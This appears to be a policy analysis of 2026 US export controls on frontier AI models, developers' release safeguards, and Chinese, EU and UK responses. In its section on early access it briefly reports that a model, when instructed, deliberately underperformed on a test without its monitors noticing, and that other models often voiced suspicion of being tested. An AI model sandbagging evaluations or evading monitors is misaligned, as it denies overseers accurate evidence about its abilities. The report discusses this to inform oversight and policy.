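Two later initiatives might have replaced these expectations with rules, but neither had by early December. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

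None of the four promises concerns government access before release, a waiting period or the choice of first customers, so the accord leaves the review framework unchanged. It does cover biological and chemical threats, which the executive order's test for covered models omits, but it relies on the companies and their auditors to look for them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

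The accord could still affect a release indirectly. Officials negotiating over a new model can now hold its developer to a list of promises. A bad report from an auditor would give them an obvious reason to ask for a delay, and OpenAI's case had shown that asking could be enough to get one.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists AI companies among the groups it will consult. The force's other named leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter and tested GPT-5.6. Clayton is connected to the framework through his main job, in which he oversees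 the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump did not specify the new body's powers. Clayton has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, and Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the body's charter warns against overregulation. Developers might take this as a sign that another shutdown is less likely, but Clayton also calls the technology a national security issue, which was the government's reason for the first shutdown.

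The body has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal government's proper role. If the count started with the announcement, the report would be due around the beginning of February 2027. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the body will also recommend ways to strengthen the federal response to hacks and other incidents "under existing authorities". Those authorities include the export control powers that Lutnick used in June, so the report could lead to more letters as easily as to a published rule.

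## July to December 2026: how developers changed their releases

Between July and early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models that were probably at least as good at hacking as the two the US government had restricted in June. None of these releases is publicly known to have led to another export-control letter. The companies took precautions, but they had started using most of them before 12 June. The clearest change that a source links to the government is that Mythos, the less restricted version of Anthropic's strongest model, was still available only to US organisations two months after the legal control ended.

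| Launch | Access at launch | What most users did not get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Fable for the public, Mythos for a set of US organisations | High-risk work in biology and cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Organisations in an OpenAI access programme, with paying users due within days | Advanced hacking work |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Ordinary customers | Advanced hacking work |
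| Gemini 4 Argon, October | A gradual rollout, with wide availability by mid-October | Answers to requests that Google's misuse defences block |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 28 October | Selected cybersecurity companies | The whole model, at first |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Fable for the public, Mythos for vetted organisations | High-risk work in biology and cybersecurity |

### Early access for officials

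If a developer shows officials a model before release, the officials have time to test it themselves. They are also less likely to learn of a weakness from another company first, as they did from Amazon in June.

Google takes part in the US government's voluntary programme for testing models before release, according to Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026). Anthropic had promised in June to give officials early access to models that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 probably both qualify, judging by their scores on hacking tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, describes the company's own tests at length but mentions no government testing.

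The UK's AI Security Institute also kept its role in testing models. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July, that the institute tested the model on its simulated networks. The agencies had not finished the US review framework in July, so this test does not settle whether developers in the framework may share their models with foreign governments.

Early access helps only if the tests are informative, and informative tests may be getting harder to design. Anthropic warned in November that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being in a test more often than its other recent models, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report. The company said this made it harder to judge how the models would behave in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model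 could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. Astra did this under instruction, so the result does not show that it would hide its abilities from government testers, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer can see how people use and misuse a model while only a few have access to it. If the safeguards fail, fewer people can exploit the failure. Organisations that defend computer systems also get a head start on attackers.

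OpenAI widened access to Astra separately from access to the model's hacking capabilities. It first released the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it in the following days. For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI began with a small group of testers and planned to extend access through another programme, Daybreak Blue.

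Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While attacking these, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

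Google was stricter with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it first gave only to selected cyber-defence companies. It planned to add other members of its Fairwind Program next and then, at an unspecified date, everyone else. The programme has 650 partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. By comparison, about 20 organisations had early access to GPT-5.6 in June (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a post that the company had also rolled out Gemini 4 Argon gradually (quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model*).

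Early access can be a commercial advantage. One Fairwind partner is Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, although the programme also includes independent firms such as CrowdStrike. OpenAI regards sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). It therefore has a business reason, as well as a safety reason, to run a programme for defenders.

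Astra's staggered rollout also frustrated users who had to wait, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon (TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

### One model with several levels of access

Like their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. This lets Anthropic sell everyone the model's abilities other than hacking, without training a second model that is bad at hacking.

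Anthropic offered two levels of access to Claude Opus 5.5 under a single name. Ordinary customers use the model with its safeguards on, while security teams can apply to use its advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a score of 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards on a test of finding known vulnerabilities again, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. On another hacking test, CyScenarioBench, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Without safeguards, the model that Anthropic recommends for everyday work therefore scored higher on both tests than the one it had restricted to vetted users three weeks earlier.

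Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter named two models. A similar letter about Mythos 5.1 would not have covered Opus 5.5, although an attacker who got past the safeguards could do nearly the same things with either model. A control based on capability would have to cover both, including the version that office workers use to edit spreadsheets.

Anthropic also lets people get some of the benefit of Mythos 5.1 without direct access. Its Claude Security product uses the model to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest fixes for a person to review. Every customer on the Enterprise plan can use the product, apparently including foreign ones. Customers get a list of flaws and patches but cannot ask the model to write an attack. This seems a sensible compromise, though a dishonest customer could submit someone else's code and exploit the flaws the scan finds.

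### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

When a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5.2, a weaker model answers it. In most Claude applications, cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests go to Opus 5. Developers who build on the model have to set up the switch themselves. An attacker who triggers the classifier gets no more help than the weaker model can give. Anthropic doesn't explain why it uses different models for the two subjects, but Opus 5 is better at hacking than Opus 4.8, which would be a good reason not to send it cybersecurity requests.

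The main drawback is that the safeguards also interrupt harmless requests. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that version 5.1 would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. Version 5.2 then cut cybersecurity blocks by about 55% from 5.1's level, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). If both cybersecurity reductions applied to the same user, 100 interruptions under Fable 5 would have fallen to about 18 by November (100 × 0.4 × 0.45). The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and both come from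 Anthropic.

Part of the reduction came from Anthropic's decision, starting with Opus 5, to let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Anthropic still blocked users from looking for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need to do because they often lack a target's source code. It applied the same rule to Fable 5.1.

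In June the government restricted Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers got it to identify vulnerabilities, at least some of them in code the researchers had written themselves. By September Anthropic apparently deliberately allowed much of this in a model with stronger hacking skills, and officials did not publicly object. This supports Anthropic's claim that most of what Amazon found was routine defensive work. The exploit demonstration would still be a problem, because the new rule allows only finding flaws.

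OpenAI relied more on training Astra to refuse. In tests with prompts designed to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's classifiers can also stop some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. The company warned that Astra's safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. A monitor for unauthorised actions can also pause a long task that has nothing to do with hacking. ChatGPT users may then be able to review the action and continue, but a task that another company's software has sent to Astra stops.

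### Checking who the user is

Anthropic has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences to check whether someone has a legitimate need for a restricted ability. A Canadian hospital's security team could have a good case for access but would still have been unable to use the model under the June letter, which covered all foreign persons regardless of their work.

OpenAI also places tighter limits on accounts it considers higher-risk. Astra refuses a wider range of their requests, and OpenAI monitors more of their activity. This can catch someone who splits an attack into innocent-looking questions, but it depends on OpenAI noticing suspicious behaviour, and a careful spy with a clean account would look like any other customer.

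Anthropic's data rules serve a similar purpose. By default, it keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. For companies that don't want Anthropic to keep their data, it is developing a system that runs the checks on data the customer stores. Until that system is ready, eligible companies can use Fable 5.2 without either arrangement, so Anthropic is less likely to spot misuse among some of its largest customers.

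None of these checks would be enough to comply with another order about nationality. A legal commentary on Mondaq reports that while the June controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. The commentary presumes that Anthropic did so to comply with the order. With this data, the company might be able to cut off only foreign users next time instead of everyone.

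Besides permission to collect data, Anthropic would need to know users' immigration status, including that of the people who use each company account. Anthropic sells a service that processes requests only in the United States, for 10% more than the standard price, but this would not have helped in June because the restriction depended on who the user was.

There is no public evidence that any of the three companies has a full plan for maintaining access for foreign staff and customers during such an order. A customer's simplest precaution is probably to keep a second supplier. A developer's own foreign researchers have no obvious equivalent, so the developer would have to seek an exemption like the one Anthropic got for its staff on 26 June.

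### Which changes came from the government

Much of this predates the June order. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview in April, and on 9 June it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two versions of one model. Fable 5 already sent risky requests to Opus 4.8. The company was also planning a programme for verified researchers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, so its later verification programmes appear to continue an earlier plan.

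Government testing goes back to at least 2025, when Anthropic reported that CAISI and its British counterpart had tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models came out. In April 2026, OpenAI was briefing governments on its models' hacking skills and planning a more permissive version for defenders (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*). It had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, when it first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity.

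Other changes followed OpenAI's own incidents and tests. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the Astra results and the July break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for urgent work on safeguards. It paused some training for two weeks and delayed parts of Astra's release. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra longer while it tightened the safety and security of their training environment. It said it had restarted a large run on 28 August.

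OpenAI attributed the delay to its safety rules, which require stronger safeguards at the Critical level, and Astra had reached that level. This explanation is specific and accounts for the delay without government involvement. Officials may still have encouraged the delay, and a company might prefer to present a delay they had requested as its own decision.

The restriction of Mythos to US organisations is different because Anthropic itself linked it to the government. Before the June order, about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access to the Mythos models. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it limited the model to a set of US organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access at home and abroad, according to tbreak. Lutnick had withdrawn the licence requirement two months earlier, and he had never named Mythos 5.1, a new model,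 in his letters.

This is the best evidence that the control kept affecting releases after it had lost its legal force. It is unclear how long the restriction lasted. In November, TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* described Mythos 5.2 as open to applicants through the two verification programmes and mentioned no nationality limit. Anthropic may have dropped the limit by then, or the article may have left it out.

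The June dispute probably also encouraged work on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic invited other developers to help draft one on 30 June, and by September OpenAI was working with industry partners on a common rating system. Both companies also set up teams to respond to reported jailbreaks around the clock. Developers can show officials a rating when someone reports a jailbreak. But OpenAI did not say this was why it worked on the system, and a company with millions of users would want to rank such reports anyway.

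### When a delay is worth its cost

Developers have to weigh delaying a release against the risk of a recall. If every lost day does equal harm, a 13-day delay that rules out an 18-day shutdown (the lengths of the two June cases) is worthwhile only when the chance of a recall is above 13/18, or about 72%.

Few developers would think a recall that likely. But a recall also has costs that do not depend on its length, such as customers who leave for good and engineers who have to drop other work. If these are worth F more days, the condition becomes

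p > 13 / (18 + F)

With F = 30, the threshold falls to 13/48, or about 27%.

A delay may only reduce the risk, however. Anthropic let officials test Fable 5's safeguards before release and still had to take the model offline. If the delay lowers the chance of a recall from p to q, it is worthwhile when

(p − q) × (18 + F) > 13

The table gives the chance of a recall above which a delay pays off.

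| Fixed costs of a recall, in days | If the delay removes the risk | If the delay halves the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 72% | Never pays off |
| 30 | 27% | 54% |
| 90 | 12% | 24% |

These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much a developer really loses from a delay. If it would have spent 10 of the 13 days on its own tests anyway, it loses only three days, and with F = 30 the first threshold drops to about 6%. But Google announced Carbon two weeks after making Argon widely available. When models follow each other that quickly, a 13-day delay can use up most of the time in which a model is the company's newest, so each of those days may be worth more than the average day lost in a later recall.

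The calculation also leaves out everyone except the developer. A delay harms a hospital that can't use the model to repair its software, and helps a company that would otherwise have been attacked. A developer could therefore make the right choice for itself and still delay too long, or not long enough, for the public.

### Less welcome incentives

A developer that fears a recall could also make the public less safe by publishing less about what its models can do. Officials cited "Mythos-level" or "Mythos-like" ability in both June cases, so publishing a high hacking score might attract their attention.

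So far the evidence suggests that developers are publicizing their models' hacking abilities. OpenAI told the public that Astra might be Critical a day after reaching that conclusion, and later published the perfect score and the two new flaws. Google promoted Carbon with hacking scores that it had measured with the safeguards off. Developers have a reason to advertise these skills because they want to sell them to defenders. They also have legal duties to report, and Anthropic's system card refers to its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

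Developers can still choose which results to emphasise, and Anthropic emphasised one that made its model look stronger. It called Mythos 5.2 its best model for finding vulnerabilities and highlighted a test on which the model found 10.2% more than Opus 5.5. Mediasat points to a footnote according to which the two models were roughly equal on Anthropic's other hacking tests. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice if a developer left out a worrying test altogether, so the published results cannot rule this out.

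A developer could also keep its best models inside the company. The review framework gives the government access before a model goes to trusted partners, so officials might never see a model with no release date. The developer could still use the model for research and to build the next one. It would give up the revenue from selling access, but it would also avoid the risk of losing customers in a recall.

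Developers use models internally before they release them. OpenAI wrote that its staff had Astra weeks before launch, and Denar.mk reports that selected partners had been using Fable 5.2 for some time before the public could. A model can therefore be useful before its public release, but there is no evidence that any company has kept a model internal to avoid the government.

Internal use isn't necessarily safer, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened during one of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI has since tightened its internal controls. It encrypts its saved copies of Astra, monitors every task in which Astra models use tools, and alerts staff who can stop the work. New Astra models must pass a behaviour test before employees can use them, and their use is restricted at first. These controls are OpenAI's own, and a rival that wanted to avoid scrutiny would not have to adopt them.

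Finally, a developer could publish a model's weights, which would put the model outside the export rules. National Law Review describes downloadable Chinese models as "free of an American off switch", a feature that could attract customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June. It estimates that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a large service that directs requests to different models.

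That figure is weak evidence that the June order drove customers away, because the article describes Chinese models' rise as the result of the previous 18 months. The figure also concerns customers' choices, so it doesn't show that fear of a recall would lead an American developer to publish the weights of its best model. That claim still rests only on argument, with no clear example. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept the weights of the models discussed here private. Publishing them would have let rivals offer the same models to customers, and let anyone try to remove the safeguards the companies had spent months on.

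## What other governments control, and how they answered the American order

When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom had no export controls that named AI models. Each could have restricted some models indirectly, through rules on particular technologies, military uses or company takeovers. China proposed a control on model weights four months later.

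### China's technology catalogue

China controls the export of know-how through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The grounds for listing a technology include national security, the public interest and public morality, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

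In August 2020 China's Commerce Ministry added speech recognition, text recognition and personalised recommendation technology to its export control list, according to the Taipei Times (2020). The first Trump administration was then trying to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok's US business. The state news agency Xinhua cited a trade expert who thought the additions could cover ByteDance's technology. If so, the company would have needed Beijing's permission to sell its recommendation algorithm to an American buyer.

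The ministry shortened the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 in December 2023. In *因时而变*, a commentary by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2024) considered the changes good news for internet and AI companies expanding abroad. But the catalogue still included recommendation technology, speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces designed for Chinese and for minority languages. The next revision, in July 2025, mainly concerned batteries and metals.

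Two older entries come closer to describing what a modern AI model can do. The full translation by CSET (2025) includes technology for translating Chinese into foreign languages, if it scores above 4.5 out of 5 on a machine-translation scale, and "vulnerability discovery and mining technology", with no threshold. Read literally, these entries could cover a language model that translates well or finds software flaws. But Chinese developers published the weights of capable models for years, so officials apparently did not read the entries that way.

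China's most prominent intervention in an AI deal in 2026 was to block Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus had moved from China to Singapore in June 2025, and Meta bought it that December. On 27 April 2026 China's main planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw, in a one-line statement reported by Chan, Leung and Chan (2026) in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that the agency used its power to review foreign investment rather than export controls.

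China also protects know-how by restricting the travel of people who have it. In May, Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The American deemed-export rule instead limits what foreign staff may learn.

### The Chinese draft of October 2026

On 7 July, a week after the US lifted its controls, Reuters reported that China was considering export controls on AI models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, describes this as mirroring the US move. According to Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026), officials had discussed limits on closed and open models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies. The American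 order may have encouraged the officials, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Manus decision and the travel curbs came before it.

On 16 October the Ministries of Commerce and of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains the proposed licence requirement for the core technology of large models, which includes their weights, source code and architecture. It would apply to a model that meets any one of these conditions:

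- at least 10^26 operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a "global leading" level, meaning a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure.

The first number is the same as in the American entry 4E091. No Chinese model was known to have reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four models already had at least 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

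The parameter test matters because it covers the Alibaba model, which a compute threshold of 10^26 operations would miss. According to its name, the model has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion for each token. By the formula C = 6ND, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, roughly 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Developers could avoid the parameter test by building models just under 2 trillion parameters, though these might be somewhat less capable.

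The ranking test adjusts to progress, since a model drops out of the top ten when enough rivals overtake it. But the draft names no ranking body, and a developer can't know a model's rank before anyone has tested it. ChinaTalk also warns that counting usage could cover models that are popular but weak.

Other entries depend on training data or on hacking ability. A model trained on data the state classifies as "important" could need a licence even if the data never left China, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Such a model is exempt if that data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets several other conditions. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code, above specified thresholds, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology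 for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would need only an export licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

The draft differs most from the American letter of June in its treatment of hosted access. The Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), exclude from the controls the use of a restricted large model through a website, app or API. A Chinese counterpart of Fable 5 could therefore have kept its foreign users. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, but lower-risk cases, such as installation on the developer's own overseas cloud, would receive an automatic licence.

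Publishing a restricted model's weights would also qualify for an automatic licence, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The ministry promised that companies could export almost as soon as they filed. Still, officials would learn of each release beforehand and could tighten the procedure later.

The announcement immediately required companies to register exports of the proposed technologies, including the licensing of model weights for use abroad, until the final catalogue appears. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. The licence requirement was not yet in force, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*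 (2026) still described the amendments as proposals.

### EU and UK law

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, requires permission to send certain items outside the Union. Its common list, Annex I, describes items by their technical features. The 2025 edition has entries for quantum computers and advanced chips but none for AI models or their weights.

The closest entry, 4D004, covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. Under this entry, a developer that fine-tuned a model to write attack code might need permission to export the model. The developer of a general-purpose model such as Fable 5 probably would not, however good the model was at hacking.

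The EU regulation also lets governments control unlisted items. Under Article 4, a national authority can tell an exporter that it needs permission because an item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to military uses in a country under an arms embargo. This resembles an is-informed letter, but it would be a poor basis for blocking access for users in Canada or Japan. Article 9 lets a member state control further items on grounds of public security or human rights. By 2025, France, Spain and the Netherlands had used it for technologies such as chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, but not for AI models.

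Under the regulation, making software available electronically to people outside the EU counts as an export. A French developer that let a Brazilian company download its model's weights would clearly be exporting them. As in the United States, it is unclear whether letting the company send questions to a model in Paris would also count as an export.

UK export law also relies on lists of specifications and on controls over military end uses. The government added entries on quantum computers and chip technology in 2024, but none that names AI models. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can also block the purchase of companies and of assets such as software. In 2022 they used the act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could try to use it to stop a licence for model weights, much as China used investment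 law against the Manus deal.

| Control | Test | Names AI models? | Covers hosted access? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's catalogue, as of 2025 | Mostly named technologies | No | Unclear |
| China's draft of October 2026 | Operations, parameters or ranking, with separate tests for data and hacking | Yes | Not for restricted large models |
| EU and UK lists | Technical specifications | No | Doubtful |
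| US entry 4E091, 2025 | Training operations | Yes | No |
| US letter of June 2026 | No stated test, only two product names | Yes | Yes, as officials applied it |

When a control names a technology such as "vulnerability discovery", officials must decide how much of it a model must be able to do before the control applies. A company can check a specification such as 2 trillion parameters for itself, but the number may have little to do with danger. The most direct approach is to measure what a model can do, which China had already tried in its catalogue for machine translation, a narrow skill with an agreed scale. Governments share no such scale for hacking, so two countries could test the same model and disagree about whether it needs a licence.

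### The reaction at the G7

The leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, met at Evian in France a few days after the American order. At a lunch attended by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". National Law Review reports that he argued doing so would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that depended on them.

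Macron thought it was good that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but he called their response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He wanted security agencies in democratic countries to cooperate, and said France would invest more in its own AI industry in case they did not.

Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron also led talks on a more immediate remedy, giving access to the most advanced models through trusted partners. The US government adopted a version of this for Mythos 5 nine days later, but its list of partners contained only US institutions.

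India was a guest at the summit, and Silicon Canals (2026) reports that its prime minister, Narendra Modi, joined Macron in asking what happens to an economy when a foreign government can switch off its AI models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) called the order an unprecedented step towards making such cut-offs normal. It proposed that Europe build more computing capacity, recruit engineers from abroad and develop its own frontier models.

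These plans would take years. The United States and China hold about 90% of the world's computing power, according to Fortune (2026). Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the magazine that Macron was trying to "play China off of the U.S." to gain leverage. The European Commission had announced a package to support European AI earlier in June, so the order added to an existing worry about depending on American technology.

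### Did customers move?

There is good evidence that Chinese models became popular abroad, but little that the June order caused it. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded over a billion times, and that about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, are based on them. The download total includes downloads from long before June. To measure the order's effect, someone would have to compare foreign customers' spending on American models before and after 12 June, and allow for new Chinese releases in the same weeks.

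Leaving American suppliers does not necessarily make a national project independent. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think is built on a Qwen model, and Singapore's main national model, SEA-LION, moved to a Qwen base. Their developers hold the weights, so nobody can switch those copies off, but they depend on Alibaba for the next generation. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that the October draft created the same uncertainty about future models for Indian businesses that use Chinese models.

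### How far behind the Chinese models were

Foreign availability depends on how good the alternatives are. The most detailed official evidence is the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI (2026), which put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated one overall score for each model with a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model i completes task j is

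p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI converted the results to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). On a task that the DeepSeek model completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

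The average combines small gaps in some subjects with large gaps in others. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On 285 difficult hacking exercises, DeepSeek scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the exercises. A foreign customer could have switched from GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek with little loss of capability in mathematics but a large loss in hacking.

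DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, whereas CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its benchmarks in advance and included tests that were not public. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls, so an independent replication would be valuable.

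The gap then seems to have narrowed. According to National Law Review, CAISI judged in July that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, was comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6. The article describes Opus 4.6 as about six months older, but the difference may be roughly four months, since CAISI's DeepSeek report, dated 1 May, describes Opus 4.6 as about two months old. On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the first Chinese model to beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. A single leaderboard is weaker evidence than CAISI's broad set of tests, and ordinary coding skill is only a rough guide to hacking skill.

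These results help clarify the dispute over Fable 5. Unlike Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 had never finished the British institute's simulated attack. If GLM-5.2 was also about as good as Opus 4.6 at hacking, no model as capable as Mythos was freely available from China in June. However, Anthropic said that a Chinese model had also found the flaws described in Amazon's report.

### When a control buys time

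An export control can keep a model's level of capability from foreign users for at most as long as foreign developers lag behind, minus the time the model was already available. Officials restricted Fable 5 after three days, so almost the whole lag remained. Foreign developers would have caught up around October 2026 if they were four months behind, or around February 2027 if they were eight months behind.

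The government gains those months only if the control stays in place. If it refuses a licence to export weights, the recipient does not get them. If it restricts hosted access, foreign users can resume using the model as soon as the control ends, so the June order gained at most 18 days.

The argument for a control is that even a short delay can prevent serious harm, because it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can use similar models. Judging by the hacking scores, the gap may also be widest in the skill that worried officials. A rival that catches up with today's model may still be behind the next one, so a government could keep adversaries a few months behind for as long as American developers stay ahead.

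The counterargument is that most customers don't need the restricted skill. A Spanish insurer that uses a model to sort claims may find a Chinese model good enough, and perhaps cheaper. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found the Chinese model cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks. If the insurer rebuilds its systems around the new model, it may not return when the control ends. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China, warned in March that American companies could keep a narrow lead in capability and still lose both the world's users and influence over technical standards.

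Moving users to downloadable models can also reduce security. Anthropic can look for misuse among its customers and report it to officials, but nobody sees what a hacker does with a downloaded model. The American review framework does not solve this, because developers submit models voluntarily. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

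Both arguments can be right about the same control. A worldwide ban on Fable 5 would have kept its strongest hacking skills for some months from foreign spies able to get past its safeguards. It would also have given the Spanish insurer a reason to leave within days. Which effect is larger depends on how many users need something that only the restricted model can do. A control on a tool used almost entirely for advanced hacking mostly delays attackers, but when a control covers a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users, the customers it drives away far outnumber the attackers it stops, unless officials restrict only the dangerous skill.

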